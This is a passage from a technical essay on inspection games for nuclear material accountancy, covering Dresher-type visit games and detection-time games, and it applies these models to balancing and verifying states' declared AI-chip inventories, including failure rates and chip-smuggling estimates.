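Avenhaus and Zamir conclude that d strongly affects what the players do but has a negligible effect on the error probabilities and on how often diversion occurs. This is true at b = 6, where the false alarm probability rises only from 1.7% to 2.0%. But at b = 0.4 the effect is large enough to matter to an honest operator, with the false alarm probability rising from 50% to 62%.

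A second set of runs fixes b at 1.2 and varies a, the inspector's loss from an alarm. With d = 0.6, raising a from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers c1 from 1.92 to 1.04. An inspector who loses more from alarms raises them sooner because q rises from 6% to 82%, which makes the same first difference much stronger grounds for suspicion. The share taken in period 1 falls from about 0.43 to 0.16.

### Why a heavier penalty can mean more undetected diversions

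When d = 0.05, the probability that a diversion occurs and escapes detection rises from 12% at b = 0.4 to 26% at b = 0.8 and 38% at b = 2.8, then falls to 35% at b = 6.

This probability is the product of q and β, and the penalty moves them in opposite directions. Because a false alarm costs the operator b here, the condition for indifference between complying and diverting becomes

β = (1 − α) · b/(1 + b)

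A heavier penalty lets the inspector relax the test, which raises β. When b doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, β rises from 14% to 33% while q falls only from 87% to 77%, so their product roughly doubles. Once β reaches 70% or more, it has little room left to rise, and the product falls because q is still falling.

Both players are nevertheless better off at b = 6 than at b = 0.4. The expected loss falls from 0.78 to 0.42 for the inspector and from 0.20 to 0.10 for the operator, mainly because false alarms almost disappear. For an inspector who loses 0.8 from every alarm, fewer alarms can outweigh more undetected diversions. A government that cared only about undetected diversions would prefer b = 0.4.

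The initial rise in the two-period runs occurs with poor measurements and an inspector who dislikes all alarms, but it does not occur in every case. The probability of an undetected diversion fell steadily as b increased from 0.25 to 9 in the illustrative single-period plant used earlier to find the equilibrium false alarm rate. In that plant, the critical amount was two standard deviations and a false alarm reduced the inspector's payoff by only 0.1.

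### A diverter who uses the first difference

Avenhaus and Zamir obtained these numbers by assuming that a diverter who has started always completes the diversion and that an operator who has taken nothing stays honest. Their equations don't show whether either would prefer to change course after seeing x1, but this can be checked from the published values for b = 2 and d = 0.2. Under the rule these values imply, the inspector raises an early alarm if x1 exceeds 2.27 and a late one if x2 + 0.94x1 exceeds 1.24. The next table gives the operator's expected payoff from each choice in period 2.

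| First difference x1 | Threshold for x2 | 0.44 taken: complete | 0.44 taken: retreat | Nothing taken: take everything | Nothing taken: stay honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.18 | 0.48 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 1.24 | 0.09 | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.39 | −0.43 | −0.66 | −0.26 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −0.90 | −0.72 | −1.13 | −0.49 |

A diverter who has taken 0.44 does better by stopping once x1 exceeds about 1.15, well below the level that triggers an early alarm. An operator who has taken nothing has a larger incentive to change course, and does better by taking the whole critical amount in period 2 whenever x1 is below about −0.07, which happens 47% of the time. The apparent gain in period 1 raises the threshold for x2, which can conceal some of the theft. Waiting for such a gain raises the operator's expected payoff from −0.17 to about −0.04.

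The computed strategies therefore describe a diverter who fixes a plan at the start and faces an inspector who values early detection, and the results on timing and penalties hold for that diverter. The strategies are not an equilibrium of the game in which the diverter can react. The argument against retreating establishes only conditions that an equilibrium with finitely many first removals would have to meet, and the numbers in the table violate them.

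Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson (2020), in *How to detect a salami slicer*, solved a continuous-time game in which the thief does react. An account balance fluctuates at random, with a variance of 1 per unit of time, and a thief may be siphoning money from it. The thief sees the natural fluctuations and can change the rate of theft at any moment, while the account holder sees only the balance. The account holder can pay a fixed cost K at any time to lock out a possible thief. Both players discount the future at a rate r.

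If K is at most √π/(2√r), the account holder pays as soon as the probability that a thief is active reaches

Kπ√r / (√π + 2K√r)

For r = 0.05 and K = 3, one of the cases Ekström and colleagues plot, this is 68%. According to their formula for the theft rate, the thief then takes 0.99 per unit of time when the account holder's suspicion is 1%, 0.73 when it is 10%, 0.41 when it is 50% and 0.25 just before the lockout. The thief steals faster after a lucky rise in the balance and slower after a fall, much like the operator in the table who takes advantage of an apparent gain. The theft never stops, because if the account holder expected no theft at some level of suspicion, changes in the balance would carry no information there, suspicion would stay the same, and the thief could steal freely. For a higher K, they found an equilibrium in which the account holder decides at random when to pay,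 with a probability that depends on the suspicion.

Their model is simpler than material accountancy in some respects. A thief who is locked out faces no penalty beyond losing future income, and there is no critical amount. The random fluctuations are independent from one moment to the next, whereas an error in one inventory count also affects the following period. The theft rates therefore do not carry over to a plant, but the case for continuing at a lower rate does not depend on these details.

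### More than two periods

For more than two periods, Avenhaus and Zamir conjectured that the inspector would raise an alarm in any period whose difference exceeded a critical value that depended on all the earlier differences, and that the diverter would stop diverting after a difference that was too high. They didn't prove this or calculate an example.

Avenhaus and Okada had already studied a record of any length, but with both players' behavior fixed in advance. Once the inspector has announced the test and the operator has responded, neither can adjust. In their version with an endless record, the inspector's loss from detecting a diversion in period t grows as exp(ν1t), and the operator's penalty shrinks as exp(−ν2t). The losses from a false alarm also shrink with time, at rate λ2 for the operator.

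If these rates are small, the exponentials are nearly linear and only the average time until an alarm matters. Let L0 be this average for an honest operator and L1 the average for a diverter who delays detection as long as possible. With h for the operator's loss from a false alarm, the operator complies if

b(1 − ν2L1) ≥ h(1 − λ2L0)

The inspector therefore looks for the test with the smallest L1 for a given L0. Avenhaus and Okada illustrate how L1 depends on L0 using a test that judges each period separately and a diverter who takes the same amount every period. If this amount equals one standard deviation and an honest operator triggers a false alarm every 20 periods on average, detection takes 3.9 periods on average. With one false alarm every 100 periods, it takes 10.8.

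This result explains why an inspector who values early detection would compare tests by their average run lengths, but it doesn't identify the best test. Avenhaus and Okada note that sequential tests have no equivalent of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The operator's payoff omits any gain from the material itself, so later detection benefits the operator only by reducing the penalty.

In most later work by Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger, the diverter decides when to start rather than how much to take in each period. *Playing for time* (2005) covers inspections that can raise false alarms or miss a diversion, with payoffs that change linearly with the time to detection. In its equilibria the operator either diverts with certainty or complies with certainty, whereas in the accountancy game the probability of diversion lies strictly between 0 and 1. Avenhaus and Krieger later used the same kind of payoff: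 a diverter detected after a time t receives a gain proportional to t, less a fixed penalty, so later detection now benefits the diverter directly. After a false alarm the players take a fixed loss and the game continues, while in the two-period accountancy game any alarm ends it.

For some materials, a deadline for detection may describe the harm better than a loss that grows steadily with delay. A diverter gains nothing from delaying detection past the deadline. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities*, use such a deadline, or critical time, for stores that hold many identical items. The IAEA derives the deadline from the time needed to turn a material into weapon components. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, it ranges from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.

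In such games, it can make little difference how much of the planning happens during play. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) compared a sequential version of a game about unannounced inspections in nuclear facilities with a "hybrid-sequential" one. They called it surprising that only the operator's strategy differed, while the inspector's equilibrium strategy and both players' payoffs were the same.

Avenhaus and Krieger's 2020 monograph classifies inspection games over time by the players' objective, whether time is discrete or continuous, who can adjust, and which errors can occur. It treats material accountancy as a separate area. They wrote that nobody had yet analyzed a game with interim inspections at discrete dates, payoffs that depend on the time to detection, and both false alarms and misses. They attributed this gap to a lack of demand from practitioners.

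## When does a diverter act if only some periods can be inspected?

In the accountancy games, a stocktaking closes every period, but measurement error can hide a diversion. In other inspection problems, an inspector who is present would recognize a violation immediately but can't be there all the time. A customs service may have too few patrol boats to watch a strait every night, and a treaty may allow only a few site visits a year. The diverter then has to guess when the inspector will come.

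### Dresher's game

Dresher gave this problem its standard form in 1962. There are n periods and k inspections, with k smaller than n. The diverter may commit at most one violation, and the inspector detects it if and only if he visits in the same period. There are no false alarms. The diverter sees every visit and so knows how many remain. For the diverter, an undetected violation is worth 1, a detected one is worth −b, and compliance is worth 0. The game is zero-sum, and Dresher set b = 1.

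At the start of a period, only the numbers of remaining periods and visits matter. Let w(n, k) be the diverter's expected payoff when n periods and k visits remain. If no visits remain, the diverter can violate safely, so w(n, 0) = 1. If the inspector can visit in every remaining period, the diverter complies, so w(n, n) = 0. In every other case, the choices in the current period give the diverter these payoffs:

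| | Diverter waits | Diverter violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | w(n−1, k−1) | −b |
| Inspector stays away | w(n−1, k) | 1 |

Neither player can afford to be predictable. The inspector visits with the probability p that makes waiting and violating equally good for the diverter, and the diverter violates with the probability q that leaves the inspector indifferent. With D = w(n−1, k−1) − w(n−1, k), the value to the diverter of seeing a visit used up, the solution is:

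- p = (1 − w(n−1, k)) / (1 + b + D)
- q = D / (1 + b + D)
- w(n, k) = 1 − (1 + b)p

For one visit in three periods with b = 1, we work backwards from the last period. When two periods remain, w(1, 0) = 1 and w(1, 1) = 0, so D = 1, p = q = 1/3, and w(2, 1) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. When three periods remain, w(2, 0) = 1 and w(2, 1) = 1/3, so D = 2/3, p = q = (2/3)/(8/3) = 1/4, and w(3, 1) = 1/2.

| Situation | Probability of a visit | Probability of a violation |
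|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Period 2, no visit or violation yet | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Period 3, no visit or violation yet | 1 | 0 |
| Any period after the visit, no violation yet | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives a 1/8 chance that the inspector detects a violation, a 5/8 chance that a violation goes undetected, and a 1/4 chance that the diverter complies throughout.

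If the inspector has found nothing to react to, it visits in periods 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last period gets twice the weight because a diverter who waits that long risks less. A diverter who violates in period 1 or 2 during the visit loses 1 + b, the gain plus the penalty. A diverter who reaches period 3 without having seen a visit knows that the inspector is coming, complies, and loses only the gain of 1. The inspector must therefore be 1 + b times as likely to visit in the last period to make all three equally attractive. For one visit in n periods, this gives each period before the last a probability of 1/(n + b) and the diverter a payoff of (n − 1)/(n + b).

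The diverter gains a lot from being able to count the visits. If the diverter could not see them, the inspector could choose k of the n periods at random, and the expected payoff from a violation would be 1 − (1 + b)k/n. In the example this is 1/3 instead of 1/2. With b = 9 it is negative, so the diverter would comply. If the diverter can see the visits, the payoff at b = 9 is still 1/6, because there is always a chance that the inspector comes early and leaves the remaining periods unguarded. As Avenhaus and Krieger note, no penalty can fully deter the diverter in this version of the game.

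A zero-sum payoff also implies that the inspector gains from catching a violator. In 1971, Höpfinger replaced this gain with a loss of a, smaller than the loss of 1 for an undetected violation. This changes the diverter's probabilities of violating but not the inspector's probabilities of inspecting, which depend only on the diverter's payoffs. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the diverter violates with probability 40% in period 1 and 67% in period 2, compared with 25% and 33% in the zero-sum game.

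### More visits, and visits that can fail

Maschler and Höpfinger independently found formulas for any number of visits and any penalty. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, present both and show that they are equal. On the payoff scale used here, Höpfinger's formula is

w(n, k) = C(n−1, k) / [bᵏ + C(n, 1)bᵏ⁻¹ + ... + C(n, k)]

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j periods out of n. Maschler's has the same numerator over (1+b)ᵏ + C(n−k, 1)(1+b)ᵏ⁻¹ + ... + C(n−1, k). The two denominators agree because they count the same event in different ways: at most k successes in n independent trials, each with a success probability of 1/(1 + b).

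The next table applies the formula to a year of twelve monthly periods.

| Visits per year | Diverter's payoff, b = 1 | Diverter's payoff, b = 9 | Chance of a visit in month 1, b = 1 | Chance of a visit in month 1, b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 15% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 22% | 9% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 41% | 10% |

When the penalty for diversion is severe, an inspector with six visits makes one in the first month only one time in ten. A violation is worth nothing on average once the visit probability reaches 1/(1 + b), where b is the penalty for a detected violation relative to the gain from an undetected one. A higher probability would waste visits, so the inspector exceeds it only when enough visits remain to cover every period. Holding a visit back is useful because it deters the diverter in all the remaining periods, while using it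 protects only one. Ferguson and Melolidakis relate this to the maxim "The threat is more powerful than the execution".

They also solve a game in which the maxim fails. Each day a polluter has one truckload of toxic waste and can either dump it in the river and risk a fine of 1, or pay a smaller amount for legal disposal. If legal disposal costs half the fine, an inspector with a single inspection in twenty days should use it on the first day with probability one half. The polluter gains nothing by waiting for the inspector to run out of inspections, since dumping today doesn't use up the chance to dump tomorrow. The inspector therefore only has to make the expected fine for dumping today equal to the price of legal disposal.

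The formula assumes that a visit never misses a violation in the same period. Suppose instead that it misses one with probability β. Violating during a visit is then worth β − b(1−β) to the diverter on average, so the effective penalty falls from b to

b′ = (1 + b)(1 − β) − 1

As long as b′ is positive, the solution for visits that detect every violation still applies, with b′ in place of b. For three visits in twelve months and b = 9, the diverter's payoff rises from 0.07 when visits detect every violation to 0.10 when they miss 20% of violations and 0.22 when they miss half.

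If β exceeds b/(1 + b), b′ is negative, and the diverter would rather violate than comply even when a visit is certain. For b = 1 this happens when visits miss more than half of all violations, and for b = 9 when they miss more than 90%. Avenhaus and Krieger prove that the solution is then much simpler. With n periods and k visits remaining, the inspector visits with probability k/n and the diverter violates with probability 1/n, whatever the payoffs. The diverter is certain to violate at some point, and the visits only reduce the expected gain, to 1 − (1−β)(1+b)k/n.

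### Material gathered over several periods

A single removal may not be enough. Von Stengel gives the example of a thief who accumulates nuclear material over several stages and earns the highest reward on reaching the target amount. In his model, the diverter can violate once in each period, and the i-th successful violation earns a reward ri, which the diverter keeps. If the inspector detects the i-th attempt, the diverter pays b·ri and the game ends. The diverter's expected payoff is

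[r1·C(n−1, k) + r2·C(n−2, k) + ...] / [bᵏ + C(n, 1)bᵏ⁻¹ + ... + C(n, k)]

with one term for each violation the diverter intends. The denominator is the one from Höpfinger's formula. The next table shows what happens in the game with three periods, one visit and b = 1.

| Rewards for successive removals | Visit in period 1 | Violation in period 1 | Diverter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
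| 1, then 1 | 25% | 42% | 0.75 |
| 1, then 3 | 25% | 55% | 1.25 |
| 0, then 1 | 25% | 75% | 0.25 |

In the last row, the material is worthless until the second removal completes a weapon, so the diverter needs two of the three periods and usually starts in the first. With twelve months, three visits and b = 1, the diverter's payoff falls from 0.55 to 0.28 if a weapon takes three removals instead of one.

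The inspector's column doesn't change, and the whole solution depends on this. A recursion treats the position after each period as a new game whose state both players know, but an inspector who stayed away in period 1 doesn't know whether a removal took place. The inspector can still play the recursive solution, but only because the best probability of visiting in period 2 is the same in both cases. Von Stengel proves that the game with an uninformed inspector has the same equilibrium payoff as the recursive one.

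The penalty must be proportional to the reward at stake for this to work. Suppose that successive removals are worth 1 and 3 but detection always costs the diverter 1. In period 2, with the visit still unused, the inspector would have to visit with probability 1/3 if nothing has been removed yet and 3/7 if the first removal has succeeded. If the penalty for the second attempt is 3 instead, both the reward and the penalty triple, and the probability stays at 1/3. Von Stengel shows that this proportionality is necessary and sufficient, provided that the diverter's payoff depends only on the number of successes and on whether detection ends the game, and that each success increases it.

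The condition also keeps the calculation small, because the recursion has only one position for each combination of remaining periods, visits and intended violations. A full game tree grows exponentially because it has a branch for every possible history. The result also holds if both the inspector and the diverter lose from a detected violation. If the inspector can commit to the probabilities in advance, the diverter complies while visits remain, then violates in every period that still offers a reward.

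Proportional penalties are hard to defend in the weapon example. If the first removal has no value until the second succeeds, a thief caught at the first removal faces no penalty except that the game ends. A government that found half a weapon's worth of plutonium missing would be unlikely to respond so leniently. Von Stengel defends these penalties on the grounds that the diverter knows what is at stake even if the inspector doesn't. That argument makes the payoffs coherent, but it doesn't make them realistic. Avenhaus and Krieger write that, as far as they know, none of the models with several violations came from the study of a real inspection problem.

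The solution also depends heavily on the rules. In a 1994 model by Sakaguchi, the game continues after a detection, and the diverter may choose how many violations to attempt. Sakaguchi's solution relied on a conjecture that Ferguson and Melolidakis proved: with suitable payoffs at the boundaries, the value of the game with several violations is the number of violations times the value with one. In an earlier version, Sakaguchi required the diverter to carry out all m violations. The diverter then violates with probability m/n and the inspector visits with probability k/n, as if neither had learned anything during the game.

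### When the payoff is the time to detection

In Dresher's game, a violation that the inspector misses in the period when it occurs is never detected. But missing nuclear material stays missing, so a later inspection can still find the loss, and the diverter gains only time. H. Diamond solved a game of this kind in 1982, and *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) describes and extends it. In Diamond's game, an inspection at the end of the year detects any violation. The inspector can also make one interim inspection at any time, which the diverter doesn't see and which detects any violation that has already begun. The diverter's payoff, and the inspector's loss, is the time between the start of the violation and its detection.

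Krieger solved the version with a limited number of possible dates in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (2008). Suppose four possible dates divide the year into fifths. The diverter can start at the beginning of the year (date 0) or on any of these dates, and a violation that starts on the day of the interim inspection is not detected until the end of the year. In equilibrium, the inspector chooses dates 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12 and never chooses date 4. The next table gives the detection time in fifths of a year, with the average over the inspector's probabilities in the last column.

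| Violation starts at | Inspection at date 1 | Inspection at date 2 | Inspection at date 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The diverter starts at date 0 with probability 1/2, at date 1 with probability 1/6 and at date 2 with probability 1/3. Against this mixture, detection also takes 5.2 months (2.17 fifths of a year) on average if the inspection is at date 1, 2 or 3, and longer if it is at date 4. Late dates help neither player, because a diverter who waits has too little time left before the final inspection, and an inspector who waits gives an early diverter too much time.

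More possible dates help the inspector. The expected detection time is 5.5 months with three dates, 4.9 with seven and 4.5 with a hundred. Krieger proved that as the number of dates grows, it approaches 12/e, or about 4.4 months, which is the value of Diamond's game, and that both players' strategies approach those in Diamond's game. This was not obvious, because the payoff jumps at the inspection date. A violation just before the inspection is detected immediately, while one just after it goes undetected until the end of the year. Krieger nevertheless advised inspectors with a finite list of dates to solve the discrete game rather than round off the continuous solution.

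The continuous solution follows from what the diverter gains and loses by waiting. Measure time in years and let h(t) be the probability density of the inspection at time t. Waiting for a short time dt brings the start of the violation closer to its detection and so costs dt. But with probability h(t)dt the inspection falls in that interval, and the violation then lasts for the remaining 1 − t. The two effects balance if

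h(t) = 1/(1 − t)

The probability that the inspector has come reaches 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, or about 7.6 months, so the inspector never comes later. The diverter starts immediately with probability 1/e, or about 37%, and otherwise at a random time before 7.6 months.

Rothenstein and Zamir allowed for false alarms and missed violations. They assumed that an investigation reveals when an alarm is false, so the only effect of a false alarm is that the diverter learns the interim inspection is over. A diverter who has been waiting then starts at once. By their formula, a 5% probability of a false alarm raises the expected detection time only from 4.41 to 4.46 months. If the inspection instead misses 20% of violations, the time rises to 5.4 months. False alarms would matter more if the payoffs included the damage they do to an honest operator.

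If the diverter can see the interim inspection, the inspector may as well come at midyear every time, which limits any violation to half a year. The diverter can guarantee an average of half a year by tossing a coin to decide whether to start at the beginning of the year or right after the inspection, because the two possible violations add up to a full year whenever the inspection takes place. Hiding the inspection from the diverter therefore shortens the expected violation from 6 months to 4.4.

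The same reasoning covers k visible inspections that each miss an ongoing violation with probability β, independently of one another. The expected detection time, in years, is

1 / (1 + k(1 − β))

The diverter is 1 − β times as likely to start right after any given interim inspection as at the beginning of the year, where β is the probability that an interim inspection misses a violation. The inspector leaves equal intervals before each interim inspection and a longer one at the end of the year, because only the final inspection is certain to detect a violation. A single interim inspection that misses 20% of violations should take place after 5.3 months, and the expected detection time is then 6.7 months.

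*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission, describes two ways to use such results. An inspectorate can calculate the detection time from the number and quality of its inspections, or fix a detection time and work out the inspections it needs. By the formula above, three perfect inspections a year give an expected detection time of three months, as do four inspections that each miss a quarter of violations.

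In *Playing for time*, Avenhaus and Canty allow any number of interim inspections, let both players adjust their plans during the year, and set the diverter's gain from delay against a fixed penalty. In the simpler games with such payoffs and no false alarms, compliance requires the penalty to exceed what the diverter gains during the expected detection time. This is a full year's gains with no interim inspection, six months' gains with one visible inspection, and 4.4 months' gains with one hidden inspection. Krieger notes that this kind of condition can be used to set the size of the sanctions.

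### Why the diverter needs a lottery here but not in the balance game

A diverter who always acted in the same month would lose every one of these games once the inspector worked out the month. A perfect inspection has no measurement error, so only the inspector's uncertainty about the date protects the diverter. In the balance game, measurement error protects the diverter instead. A diverter who can divide the total across periods can follow one fixed plan against the cumulative test, even if the inspector knows the plan.

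The best ways to divide the total are also opposite in the two kinds of game. Spreading the loss helps the diverter against an inspector who tests the periods separately, but when the inspector makes visits, each additional removal is another chance to be caught. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a smuggling game by Hohzaki in which the smuggler may split the contraband into portions and a patrol's chance of detection doesn't depend on the size of the load. The smuggler's best strategy is to move either all of the contraband or none of it each night.

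## What plays the part of measurement error in a balance of AI chips?

In the accountancy games, only measurement error can hide a loss. Unlike plutonium in solution or powder, an AI chip is a separate object with a serial number, so inspectors who count every chip make almost no measurement error. The uncertainty comes from the figures they compare with the count, several of which the state itself supplies.

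### The chip balance

For a state that declares its AI chips, one year's balance is

inventory difference = declared opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − closing count

Retirements include both chips that failed and working chips that their owners scrapped. In the following illustrative ledger, all chips are the same model:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Declared opening stock | 1,000,000 |
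| Production | 50,000 |
| Imports | 250,000 |
| Exports | 20,000 |
| Retirements | 30,000 |
| Book stock | 1,250,000 |
| Closing count | 1,247,500 |
| Inventory difference | 2,500 |

If the other entries are correct, 2,500 chips are missing. If the material were plutonium, the inspector would ask whether measurement error could produce a difference of this size. Because chips have serial numbers, the inspector can instead list the missing ones and ask the owners to explain each, and then has to decide which explanations to accept.

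Serial numbers also prevent gains and losses from offsetting each other. If 2,500 registered chips have left a site and 2,500 unregistered ones have arrived, comparing the lists of serial numbers reveals the difference even though the totals agree.

Checking more than a million serial numbers is a lot of work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit declared data centers and look for a random sample of the chips that should be there. If k of N registered chips are missing, a sample of n includes at least one of them with a probability of about

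1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

Of the chips in the ledger, 0.2% are missing, and a sample of 1,500 has a 95% probability of including at least one missing chip. If only 250 were missing, the sample would have to be ten times as large. Sampling introduces a random error, but the inspector controls its size by choosing the sample size n. Sampling causes no false alarms if the register is correct, because an honest owner can produce every chip in the sample.

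Chip models differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The figures in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, imply that an Nvidia A100 counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents and the newer B200 as about 2.5. A clerk who enters 1,000 B200s as H100s therefore creates an error of about 1,500 H100-equivalents, even though no chips have moved. The inspector can avoid this by closing a separate balance for each model and converting only the result.

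### Which errors can the state influence?

The models assume that a diverter can shift the mean of the inventory difference but can't change the distribution of its errors. They also treat random errors, which partly cancel over the years, differently from a shared bias, which adds up. The entries in a chip balance differ on both points:

| Entry | Random from year to year | Shared bias | Under the diverter's influence |
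|---|---|---|---|
| Opening declaration | Clerical mistakes, which enter only once | Chips left out stay out every year | Yes, the state writes it |
| Production and trade | Late entries, misread models | Sales channels that the records never cover | Domestic records yes, foreign sellers' records much less |
| Retirements | The number of chips that happen to fail | A wrong estimate of the failure rate | Yes, owners decide what to retire and report |
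| Closing count | Sampling error | Sites left out every year | Yes, if the state decides which sites to show |

Late entries in the trade records are most like the stocktaking errors in the nuclear models. Suppose a foreign seller records a shipment of 2,000 chips in December and the chips arrive in January. The December count misses them, so the first year shows an apparent loss of 2,000 chips and the second an apparent gain of 2,000. The loss and the gain cancel out in the cumulative test.

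Gaps in what the records cover are more persistent. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some customers buy from Nvidia directly and others from server builders, distributors or resellers. There are only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip's paper trail. If small resellers bring 5,000 unrecorded chips a year into declared data centers, the totals show an apparent gain of 5,000 every year. That gain would hide the removal of 5,000 registered chips from an inspector who looked only at totals.

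Existing records may cover only part of the balance. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has quantities and end users from license applications and export filings. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these records show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today, and the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centers with a special authorization, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep such logs and report twice a year. For most exported chips, BIS could therefore fill in the ledger's imports but not its retirements or closing stock.

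A state can more easily falsify its own production records than those of a foreign supplier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking declarations against several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors. It argues that even a secret government program will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. This check is weaker for a state that makes its own chips, because the declaration and the sales records may then come from the same government.

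### Failed and retired chips

Published failure rates differ widely, mainly because studies count different things. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. Its 448 A100s produced 14,821 critical errors, but staff replaced only four A100s in 895 days. They also replaced two of the system's 608 H100s in 146 days. That makes six replacements in about 1,342 chip-years, or 0.45% a year.

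*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a year's experience with 128 second-hand V100s, an older Nvidia model. The operators recorded 58 incidents and resolved 50 without replacing anything. The other eight involved one AI chip, two network cards and five ordinary processors. The paper's annual failure rate of 6.25% includes all eight, while the rate for the AI chips alone is 0.8%.

Higher figures come from sources that count interruptions or repairs. Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, derived a failure rate of about 9% a year from 220 chip and memory failures that interrupted a training run at Meta within 54 days. *ReviveMoE* (2026) quotes hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month from IBM, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor.

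| System | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Replacement of the chip | 0.36% a year |
| Delta, H100 | Replacement of the chip | 0.8% a year |
| Second-hand V100s | Replacement of the chip | 0.8% a year |
| Second-hand V100s | Replacement of any device | 6.25% a year |
| Meta, H100 | Interruption of training by a chip or its memory | 9% a year |
| IBM | Hardware failure, often with vendor repair | 2–5% a month |

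A state with a million chips could thus write off 4,500 or 90,000 of them a year and cite published data for either number. Only chips that are replaced should count as losses in the balance. A chip that works again after a restart never leaves the stock, and one sent to the vendor for repair is only temporarily absent, which again produces errors of opposite sign in neighboring years.

Suppose the inspector uses the Delta rate of 0.45% to predict failures in this stock of a million chips. If chips fail independently, the number of failures varies from year to year with a standard deviation of only about 67. But the rate is estimated from only six replacements, which are consistent with rates from 0.16% to 0.97% a year, or 1,600 to 9,700 chips. A wrong estimate would distort every year's balance in the same direction. In this entry, the shared bias is therefore far larger than the random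 error.

Failures aren't fully independent either. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes nearly seven years of data on 19,319 chips from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The system lost contact with 1,127 of them, and another 3,093 had an uncorrectable memory error as their first failure. Chips in the top cage of a cabinet survived less often than those at the bottom, where the cold air enters. A poorly cooled data center could therefore have many more failures than average for several years, which would make an honest owner look like a diverter.

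Most chips probably leave service for economic reasons before they break. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server, and Google's statement that it still runs eight-year-old chips at full load. He traces the common claim that chips last at most three years to an anonymous social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect. In the best-cooled part of Titan, over 95% of the chips survived three years.

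The economic life may still be short. In Fortune (2026), an investment analyst named Brightman estimates that AI hardware loses its value in about three years. By his figures, an H100 earns $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that where electricity is limited, an owner can earn more by giving the old chip's power to a newer one. When owners retire chips then depends on electricity prices, rents and the next product launch. In a steady stock of a million chips, an inspector couldn't call either 250,000 or 125,000 retirements a year implausible, because owners might replace their chips after four years or after eight.

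The state can choose this number, which violates the assumption about errors. If the inspector accepts any claimed failure rate up to 1% a year, a state with a million chips and a true failure rate of 0.45% can report 5,500 working chips a year as failed without any risk of an alarm. Better statistics won't help as long as the inspector enters the state's own claim in the balance.

One remedy is to enter the inspector's independent estimate of retirements instead. Excess claims then show up as a loss, and the diverter can again shift only the mean. However, this introduces a large shared bias and causes false alarms for honest owners with unusually many failures. The other remedy is to accept a retirement only if the owner hands over the chip. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, to certify their destruction and prevent anyone from repairing them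 for use elsewhere. Each retirement then becomes an item that the inspector can count, and failure rates no longer matter for the balance.

### How large is the opening stock?

Nobody has a complete list of existing AI chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that there were already millions and that they knew of no central tracking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips without a known owner.

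Estimates of chip smuggling into China show how wide the uncertainty can be for a single country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips were smuggled to China in two ways and combined the results. The first method starts with the diverted chips alleged in indictments and press reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Correcting for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, then adds chips that bypass this market, for a median of 700,000. The first result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is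 detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, guided by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers values from 10% to 80%.

An earlier estimate for 2024 alone appears in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips and a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's comparison puts both estimates in the same units, with 90% intervals in parentheses:

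| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
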